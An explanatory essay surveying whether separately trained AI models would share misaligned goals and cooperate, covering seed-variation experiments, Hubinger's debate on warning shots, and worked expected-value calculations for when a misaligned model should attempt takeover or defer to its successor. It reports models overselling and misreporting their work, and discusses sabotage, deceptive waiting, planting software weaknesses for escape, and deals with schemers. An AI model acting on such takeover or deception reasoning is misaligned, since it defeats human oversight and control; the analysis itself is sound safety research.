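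Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. The researchers then tested whether the copies relied on a shortcut, which was to assume that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This shortcut often gave the right answer in the training data, but it fails when the words change places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, the best copy scored 66% and the worst scored 0%.

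This study became well known for the variation it found between copies, but the copies also agreed a great deal. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, and no copy got more than 4% of cases like this right.

The formula for shared and individual departures can be applied here, taking perfect accuracy as the target. On sentences where the subject and object swap places, the average score was 19% and the standard deviation was 17 points. The shared part is then

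81² / (81² + 17²) = 96%.

The shared part is over 99.9% for the passive sentences. The copies varied most on sentences containing a phrase such as "behind the manager". For example, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply that the doctors saw the manager. Scores on these sentences ranged from 4% to 76%, with an average of 41% and a standard deviation of 18 points, so the shared part is 91%.

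However, the result depends heavily on the target. If the target is the 50% expected from guessing, the shared part is still 77% for the swapped sentences but only 20% for the sentences whose scores varied most, because the average score on those was already close to 50%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies fall into two groups rather than simply varying from bad to good. One group uses grammar with some success, and the other mostly relies on which words are present. The two groups also occupy separate regions of possible weights. Gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group into those of a copy in the other would make it worse at the original task partway through.

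All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT model. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining too would produce even more variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides evidence for this in much smaller networks. Yang and Park pretrained 278 networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so each network had to learn its own map.

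Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In training, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two regions. The networks had finished pretraining with nearly equal errors, yet their best scores on the mixed cities ranged from 7% to 50%. For seven of the networks, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning under 14 seeds. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed, except in networks on the borderline between failing and succeeding.

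Again, most networks failed, with 216 of the 278 showing no clear ability to handle the mixed cities. Copying a successful network's internal map into two of the failed networks raised their scores to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the successful network's outputs didn't help, although it brought their ordinary answers closer together. These tests measure an ability, not a goal, but if goals work the same way, two models that answer familiar questions alike could still develop differently with further training.

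### The red line and the yellow gem

Experiments on agents that move around come closer to measuring goals. In addition to their CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it generally went to the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler maze in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first batch of 100, which differed only in their random seeds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but still moved around the maze competently. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line and others went to the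 gem.

The agents probably saw yellow differently from people. A digital image has separate channels for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line using either one. An agent that used the green channel later had trouble seeing a red line and went to the gem, but it could see a green line and chose that over the gem. An agent that used the red channel did the opposite. It would therefore be wrong to say that the agents wanted yellow things, just as it would be wrong to say that the hummingbirds want sugar if they can't distinguish it from certain amino acids.

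The mazes' backgrounds seem to have affected how many agents learned the same preference. The first mazes had textured backgrounds that were uneven across the colour channels, which may have made one channel more useful. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used plain black backgrounds and offered agents a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. The colour channel doesn't explain everything, though, because an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

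A few agents were unlike any others. Among 512 that learned to find a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces a particular unusual preference, a researcher who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of seeing it. A company that trains its largest model once can't know whether that model is typical of what its method produces. Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise the possibility that a large model could be atypical in this way, but warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape.

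### Do larger networks vary less?

Most of these networks are tiny compared with current AI models, and there are two technical reasons to think chance matters less in large networks.

The first concerns the variance between runs, which is how far each network's prediction tends to be from the average across runs. Several groups found that this variance rises as networks get larger, peaks at about the size where a network can just fit all its training examples, and then falls. Past that size, larger networks would make increasingly similar predictions.

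The second is that, even before training, a network with random weights is much more likely to follow a simple rule than a complicated one. Suppose two rules fit all the training examples, but random weights produce one of them 1,000 times as often as the other. If training roughly follows those odds, about 999 runs in 1,000 will learn the more common rule. If that rule is a wrong goal, such as going right in CoinRun, nearly all the trained networks will share it.

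An AI safety researcher who used both points to argue that future AI systems will be alike had several doubts. Variance might not fall for other designs and tasks, and one analysis found that the fall depends on the ratio of examples to features per example. Some variance also remains in large networks. It looks small, but nobody has defined how similar two models' predictions must be for the models to count as equally well aligned. A preference for simplicity probably doesn't explain everything a network learns, so differences in training methods could still matter.

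Other direct evidence suggests that variance does not fall steadily as models grow. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation of the error rate was 2.24 percentage points for the larger version and 0.80 for the smaller, apparently because fine-tuning the larger one was unstable. One of the two largest models in the emergent misalignment table also has the largest gap between seeds.

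A more basic problem is that researchers usually measure this variance on examples like those in training. The 100 copies of BERT barely varied on such examples, and any two gave the same answer 93% of the time. Their differences appeared on examples where the shortcut failed, which is also where a wrong goal would become visible.

The preference for simplicity fits the maze results better. When one rule is easier to learn than the others, most runs should learn it. But if the red and green channels are equally easy to use, this preference favors neither, and which one a network uses depends on the random seed.

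### Different attempts by the same model

*The Hot Mess of AI* examines how much a single trained model varies from one attempt to the next, rather than how much networks differ from each other. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and answered questions about risky behaviour by AI. The researchers generally collected at least 30 responses to each question.

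The study divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Suppose a model should set a thermostat to 20 degrees, and on five attempts it chooses 22, 26, 20, 24 and 28. The average is 24, so the bias is 4. The variance around 24 is 8. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, 16 + 8 = 24, so a third of it comes from variance. The study calls this fraction error-incoherence. It uses a related formula for multiple-choice questions, where a model gives a probability for each answer.

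Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because hard questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short responses to the same question. The long responses were less consistent but about as accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

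Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less consistent. Averaging several attempts improved consistency because it reduces variance without affecting bias. An AI acting in the real world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because a more capable model may follow a wrong reward more consistently, and this kind of bias could come to dominate the errors. The method requires a known right answer, so it reveals little about goals in open-ended situations.

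None of this measures whether different models share a fault. Suppose one company's model always sets the thermostat to 24 and another's always sets it to 16. Both are consistent, but they have opposite faults. If both models instead vary between attempts around an average of 24, each is inconsistent, but they have the same fault on average. Inconsistency could make shared goals less dangerous, since a model that behaves inconsistently may not carry out a long plan, but it isn't evidence that the models' goals differ.

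### How close is this to the human mixture?

The experiments bear on different levels, depending on what the systems had in common before they diverged:

| Level | What the systems share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by one model | All their weights | *The Hot Mess of AI* |
| Variants of one run | Pretraining | McCoy and colleagues; Haseeb and Tahir; the two seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein |
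| Separate runs | Design and training method, but not weights | Ramanauskas and Şimşek; Yang and Park |
| Separate runs by different companies | Some text and methods | Differences between model families in Schreiber and Goldstein |

The last two rows both cover separate runs. The last row is closest to the question about AI companies but has the weakest evidence. The model families in that study differ in size, design and data at once, and each model had only two seeds. The researchers also introduced the fault deliberately, so the study shows how different models respond to the same flawed training, not which wrong goals they would acquire on their own.

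Separately trained AI models may be more alike than separate evolutionary lineages because companies train on much of the same text and use similar reward methods. The models may therefore develop the same faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on tasks that are hard to check. It attributes this to rewards that favour looking successful, and predicts much the same behaviour in other companies' models. This evidence comes from one person's experience with two models from one company, and some users reported that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

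The results roughly resemble the human mixture of shared and individual preferences. People share a liking for sweetness but have different favourite foods, and most copies of BERT relied on the same shortcut but differed in how often it misled them. In both cases, the common part seems to come from shared machinery and a shared problem. But the similarity between separately trained networks varies so much between experiments that no single percentage describes it, just as none describes how alike people are. Nearly every copy of BERT failed on the passive sentences, while agents in the black mazes divided almost evenly between red and green.

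People's values differ partly because their genes and experiences differ, whereas these networks often diverged after seeing the same data. McCoy and colleagues point out that the contrast is especially sharp in language. Children hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar, but 100 copies of BERT trained on the same sentences did not. Inherited machinery probably keeps human learners more alike than these networks were. If so, chance alone may separate two models more than the variety in human values suggests, even when their developers did everything the same way.

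## If AI models shared misaligned goals, would they act together?

Two companies' models with the same wrong goals would be more dangerous if they also helped each other. In 2020 Hubinger argued that they probably would, because advanced AI systems will be very alike and similar systems will cooperate easily.

### Why advanced systems might be alike

Hubinger argues that because training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, a company that has trained one can afford to run many copies. When it needs a model for a new job, it will usually fine-tune the one it has. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license that model than to build a rival. A government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign model may train its own, but a failed training run would be so expensive that the safest choice is to repeat a training method that has already worked.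 Smaller and more reckless groups may eventually be able to afford the same training, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of theirs.

Hubinger therefore expects AI systems to be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. This could happen even if progress is slow and many organizations compete.

One commenter supports this with the history of fighter planes. Almost all the planes of the First World War were biplanes, but by the Second, the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Japanese Zero were all metal-skinned monoplanes. Others reply that vehicles vary enormously, and that the Manhattan Project developed two designs of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better. Similar designs also do not guarantee similar aims, since the Spitfire and the Messerschmitt had much in common but were flown by pilots on opposing sides.

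### Four routes to the same misaligned goal

A critic in the comments asked why misaligned goals, in particular, should be alike. Hubinger gave four reasons:

1. Exact copies of a system have the same goals.
2. A misaligned model that helps to build the next one can steer it towards its own goals.
3. If developers make the next model by fine-tuning the current one, they will mostly preserve the goals it already has.
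4. Even a new training run will usually produce similar proxies if the process stays the same, because the process favours goals that are simpler or faster to compute.

Copying is the most reliable of these, although Hubinger makes a partial exception for goals about the system itself, such as its own survival. He expects copies to cooperate fairly well even with such goals.

It is less clear that a model could deliberately pass its goals to a successor. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that the company has already failed to align this model, despite having every advantage. The model would have to succeed where the company failed, while working in secret and with less feedback. It may also have had little time to work out its own values, so it might not know which goals to give its successor.

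The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that developers can easily change a narrow, noticeable behaviour between model generations, but that broad attitudes or goals could be much harder to change. But fine-tuning models on insecure code sometimes made them broadly hostile.

The fourth reason is closest to the human comparison. Another commenter expected failed training to leave each model with a more or less random goal. Hubinger replied that the goals might look random to us but still differ little between training runs. The experiments with retrained networks gave some support to both views.

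The critic's main objection is that "alike" can mean several things. Companies may use nearly the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on very different data, and the critic thinks alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that these differences matter only until a model is general enough to do every task its developers need. After that, he argued, fine-tuning only determines which task the model does, not whether it is really trying to do the task or is pursuing some proxy of its own.

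When the critic asked whether this was true of GPT-3, a language model released that year, Hubinger said he had in mind systems that search fairly coherently for ways to reach an objective, and that he was quite unsure. His answer may not apply to recent models either. Redwood Research attributes much of their misbehaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than to a single coherent goal. If a model's motives change with the task, fine-tuning could easily alter the mixture, and it is hard to say what two such models would need to have in common to have the same goal.

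### People are alike and still fight

The critic also objected that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical systems could conflict if each cared about itself.

Hubinger replied that AI systems will be far more alike than people are. He accepted that some would have preferences about themselves, at least if they served users with such preferences. His main point was that people and their aligned AIs would never have to bargain with a misaligned AI, because aligned and misaligned systems would not exist at the same time. If he is right that AIs will be so alike, that removes one source of conflict, but it doesn't show that several misaligned AIs would cooperate with one another.

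The human case supports the critic here. Two hungry people with one loaf of bread might fight over it because they have the same drive. If one of them ate only grass, they would have no reason to fight. Identical twins are the closest humans come to being copies, but when one twin eats dinner, the other is still hungry. The wish for status divides people even more sharply.

People cooperate a great deal. They love their relatives, trade, protect their reputations and obey laws that punish cheating. These give them reasons to care what happens to others, or at least to act as if they do. AI systems might have equivalents. One commenter suggests that similar designs could make it easier for AIs to verify one another's intentions, and so to trust one another's promises, but warns that this would also make threats more believable.

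Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of takeover in CCF world* describes how AIs might divide into factions. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, imagined three to ten companies that can train the largest models. All copies of one company's model might have the same values and act almost like an ant colony, making treaties with the other companies' models. Humans, with billions of competing aims, would be at a disadvantage. If companies fine-tuned each copy differently enough to change its values, the factions would be smaller and people might have more room to bargain. Kokotajlo thought encouraging this variety might help a little, but only if many assumptions all held.

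To work together, copies of a model would also need to want the same outcome. They can do so if every copy wants its company's model to stay in use. But if every copy wants high ratings for its own answers, each wants a different outcome, like hungry twins who each want food for themselves.

### Fewer warning shots?

A model that developers are about to replace may have only one chance to achieve its goals. If its successor will have different goals, the model might try to seize control even though it will probably fail. That attempt would be a warning shot, a recoverable failure that shows people the danger before a catastrophe. If the successor will have the same goals, the model loses little by waiting. Hubinger concludes that misaligned AIs with the same goals would wait until they could all act together and people could no longer recover, so warning shots from deceptive models would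 be rare.

*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* makes the opposite case. A model with a very unusual goal can't expect later models to share it, so it should act soon, even if its chance of success is low. The essay imagines an attack that kills "only" 100,000 people and frightens everyone else into being more careful. It also supposes that developers could give models different goals by modestly changing the design and the random seed. That may be too hopeful, given how many mistakes the 100 copies of BERT shared.

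Hubinger's critic listed five ways in which people might get a warning, and the two disagreed about how many of them depend on likeness:

| Source of the warning | Rarer if AIs are alike? Critic | Rarer if AIs are alike? Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad | No | Unsure |
| A misaligned AI bungles a deceptive plan | No | Yes |
| A capable AI facing replacement tries a plan that will probably fail | No | Yes |
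| A person demonstrates that an AI is misaligned | No | No |
| Another AI demonstrates it | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger thought that many AIs acting together would be less likely to bungle a plan, and that an AI had less to lose from being replaced if its successor was similar. He also defined "warning shot" more strictly than the critic, who thought laboratory evidence could be enough if it convinced the experts. Hubinger required the model to cause obvious harm in the real world, and he compared a discovery in the laboratory to studying reactor meltdowns without ever having had Chernobyl.

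They also disagreed about whether AIs would misbehave in small ways first. People lie and cheat long before they could take over a country, and the critic expected the same of AIs. Another participant compared misaligned AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew's anger may grow over months, but sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning.

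The critic agreed about mutinies, but thought they covered only one kind of warning. Assuming that AI improves gradually and that nobody has solved the problem beforehand, the critic estimated the chance of several others:

- 95% for minor harm, such as an assistant that lies about what it can do to get its own way
- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement
- 60% for major damage
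- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

These were one person's guesses, and both sides agreed that the last kind was unlikely. Shared goals mainly give an AI a reason not to make a bid for power that would fail. They do much less to prevent a careless lie or a clumsy theft, especially by a model that isn't planning for its successors.

### Three models and their successors

*How much overlap is there between the utility function of GPT-n and GPT-(n+1)* gives a simple rule for a misaligned model that expects developers to replace it in about a year. If its successor will have exactly the same goals, the model should let the successor try to achieve them, because the successor is smarter and more likely to succeed. If their goals differ enough, the model should try now, perhaps even if its chance of success is small.

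Invented numbers show how much difference is enough. Suppose the older model has a 2% chance of taking over. The newer one will have a 40% chance if nobody is alarmed, but only 10% if the older one has tried and failed. The older model gives 100 points to its own success and none to continued human control. Let v be the fraction of those points that it gives to the newer model's success. Then

waiting = 40v

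acting now = 2 + 0.98 × 10v = 2 + 9.8v.

Waiting is better if v is above about 0.07.

In the simplest case, both models want the world's computers to work out as many digits of pi as possible, and neither minds which of them is in charge. For the older model v is 1, so waiting is worth 40 points and acting now is worth 11.8. This gives it a strong reason to defer, but only because a failed attempt would put people on their guard. If the newer model still had a 40% chance of success after the older one failed, acting now would be worth 41.2 points, and the older model would do slightly better by trying first. Such a model therefore has more reason to avoid alerting people when they are good at responding to warnings.

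Suppose each model wants high ratings for its own answers. A newer model that seized control would give itself perfect ratings and have no reason to help the older one. The two models have the same drive, but v is 0. The older model therefore has no reason to defer, since waiting is worth nothing to it and acting now is worth 2 points. It might not attack anyone either, since it could prefer to keep answering questions well and collect good ratings while it can.

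Partly shared drives are harder to judge. Suppose the older model's goal is to fill the world with chess puzzles and crosswords, while the newer model's goal is to fill it with chess puzzles and sudokus. If the newer model would divide its resources equally, half would go to chess puzzles, which are part of the older model's goal, and v would be 0.5. But if sudokus take far fewer resources to make, the newer model might make nothing else, and v would be 0.

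| What the models want | v | Waiting | Acting now | Reason to defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi, whoever computes them | 1 | 40 | 11.8 | Yes |
| High ratings, each for itself | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Chess puzzles in common, resources divided equally | 0.5 | 20 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Chess puzzles in common, but only sudokus made | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

So we can't tell whether two models have reason to act together by counting the drives they share. That depends on how much the world the newer model would actually produce overlaps with the one the older model is aiming for. A small overlap can be enough, because the newer model is so much more likely to succeed.

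This is a problem for the same essay's proposal that developers deliberately give successive models different goals and replace them often, so that the weaker ones reveal themselves. With these numbers, developers would have to get the overlap in outcomes below 7%. If they did, they would encourage the attempts they feared, and one in 50 of those would succeed.

### Paying a model not to wait

People might instead offer the older model something better than either choice. Stastny and colleagues propose making deals with misaligned models whose chance of gaining significant control of the future is less than 1%. A model that revealed its misalignment or helped with safety research would get money to spend on harmless things it values.

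The alternative is to rely on a successor, and they see three ways this could work. The successor might have similar goals by default, it might reward the older model for its help, or the older model might manage to shape the successor's training. They think similar goals are "basically ruled out" as a solution for a model with self-regarding preferences. As they explained to a reader, a successor that wants inputs that feel good to it doesn't necessarily want to give the older model any.

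A model might help another model with different goals if it expected a reward later. For example, it could hide a weakness in a company's software so that a later model can escape, hoping for a share of whatever that model gains. But the later model may not exist yet, so the two can't agree on terms, and once it has escaped it could keep everything. Because people already exist and can negotiate, Stastny and colleagues expect them to be better trading partners. The model would still have to trust people to keep their side of the deal.

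The price depends on how much the older model likes the alternative. In one of their illustrations, if the early AI cooperates, humans end up in control 90% of the time and later AIs 10%. If it sabotages people's work, the chances are 50% for humans, 1% for the early AI and 49% for later AIs. Suppose people pay only if the AI cooperated, and measure the payment p as a fraction of what complete control would be worth to it. With v as before, it should accept if

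0.9p + 0.1v > 0.01 + 0.49v.

If the later AI's victory is worth nothing to the early AI, an offer of a little over 1% is enough. If v is 0.5, people would have to offer about 23%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives as one reason for hope about deals that neither people nor an early AI can be confident that later AIs will share their goals. If Hubinger is right about how alike AI models would be, the early AI could be more confident, and people would have to offer it much more.

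### Would an AI want a successor at all?

Developers build successors whether or not the current model wants them to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI given the choice would have reason not to build anything more capable than itself.

His example is an AI that makes paper clips and is thinking of building a better one. If each AI counts only the clips it makes itself, the new AI will be a stronger rival for the same steel. The first AI could avoid this by having both of them count every clip, whoever makes it, but the training might still go wrong. Perhaps the first AI got its rewards by bending metal and came to care about bending, while the new one might discover that casting is faster and come to care about that instead. The first AI would then see the new one as wasting wire, even though it made more clips.

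Changing its own code would carry the same risk, since the altered AI might have different goals and not want to change back. Making exact copies avoids new training, but copies that each want to bend metal themselves would still compete. Salib expects training to usually produce self-regarding goals like this, because it has to reward a model for what the model itself does. A model rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little.

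That last step is doubtful. People learn to love partly through reward, yet a father wants his daughter to be happy even after his death. A model could likewise learn to want a result, no matter who brings it about.

Salib thinks that seeing this danger is easier than building a better AI, which is easier than making sure that the better AI has the right goals. AIs of roughly human ability would therefore want progress to stop until they had solved the alignment problem for themselves. They might even sabotage human research on more capable models. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues instead that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. But this helps only if the improved AI still has the original AI's goal, and Salib argues that the original can't count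 on that.

Salib and Hubinger can't both be right about the same models. If each new training run produced the same goal, and that goal were an outcome like having more digits of pi calculated, an AI would have little to fear from its successor and good reason to wait for it. But if two AIs each want to make all the paper clips themselves, the older one has a reason to help people stop the newer one, even though they have the same drive.
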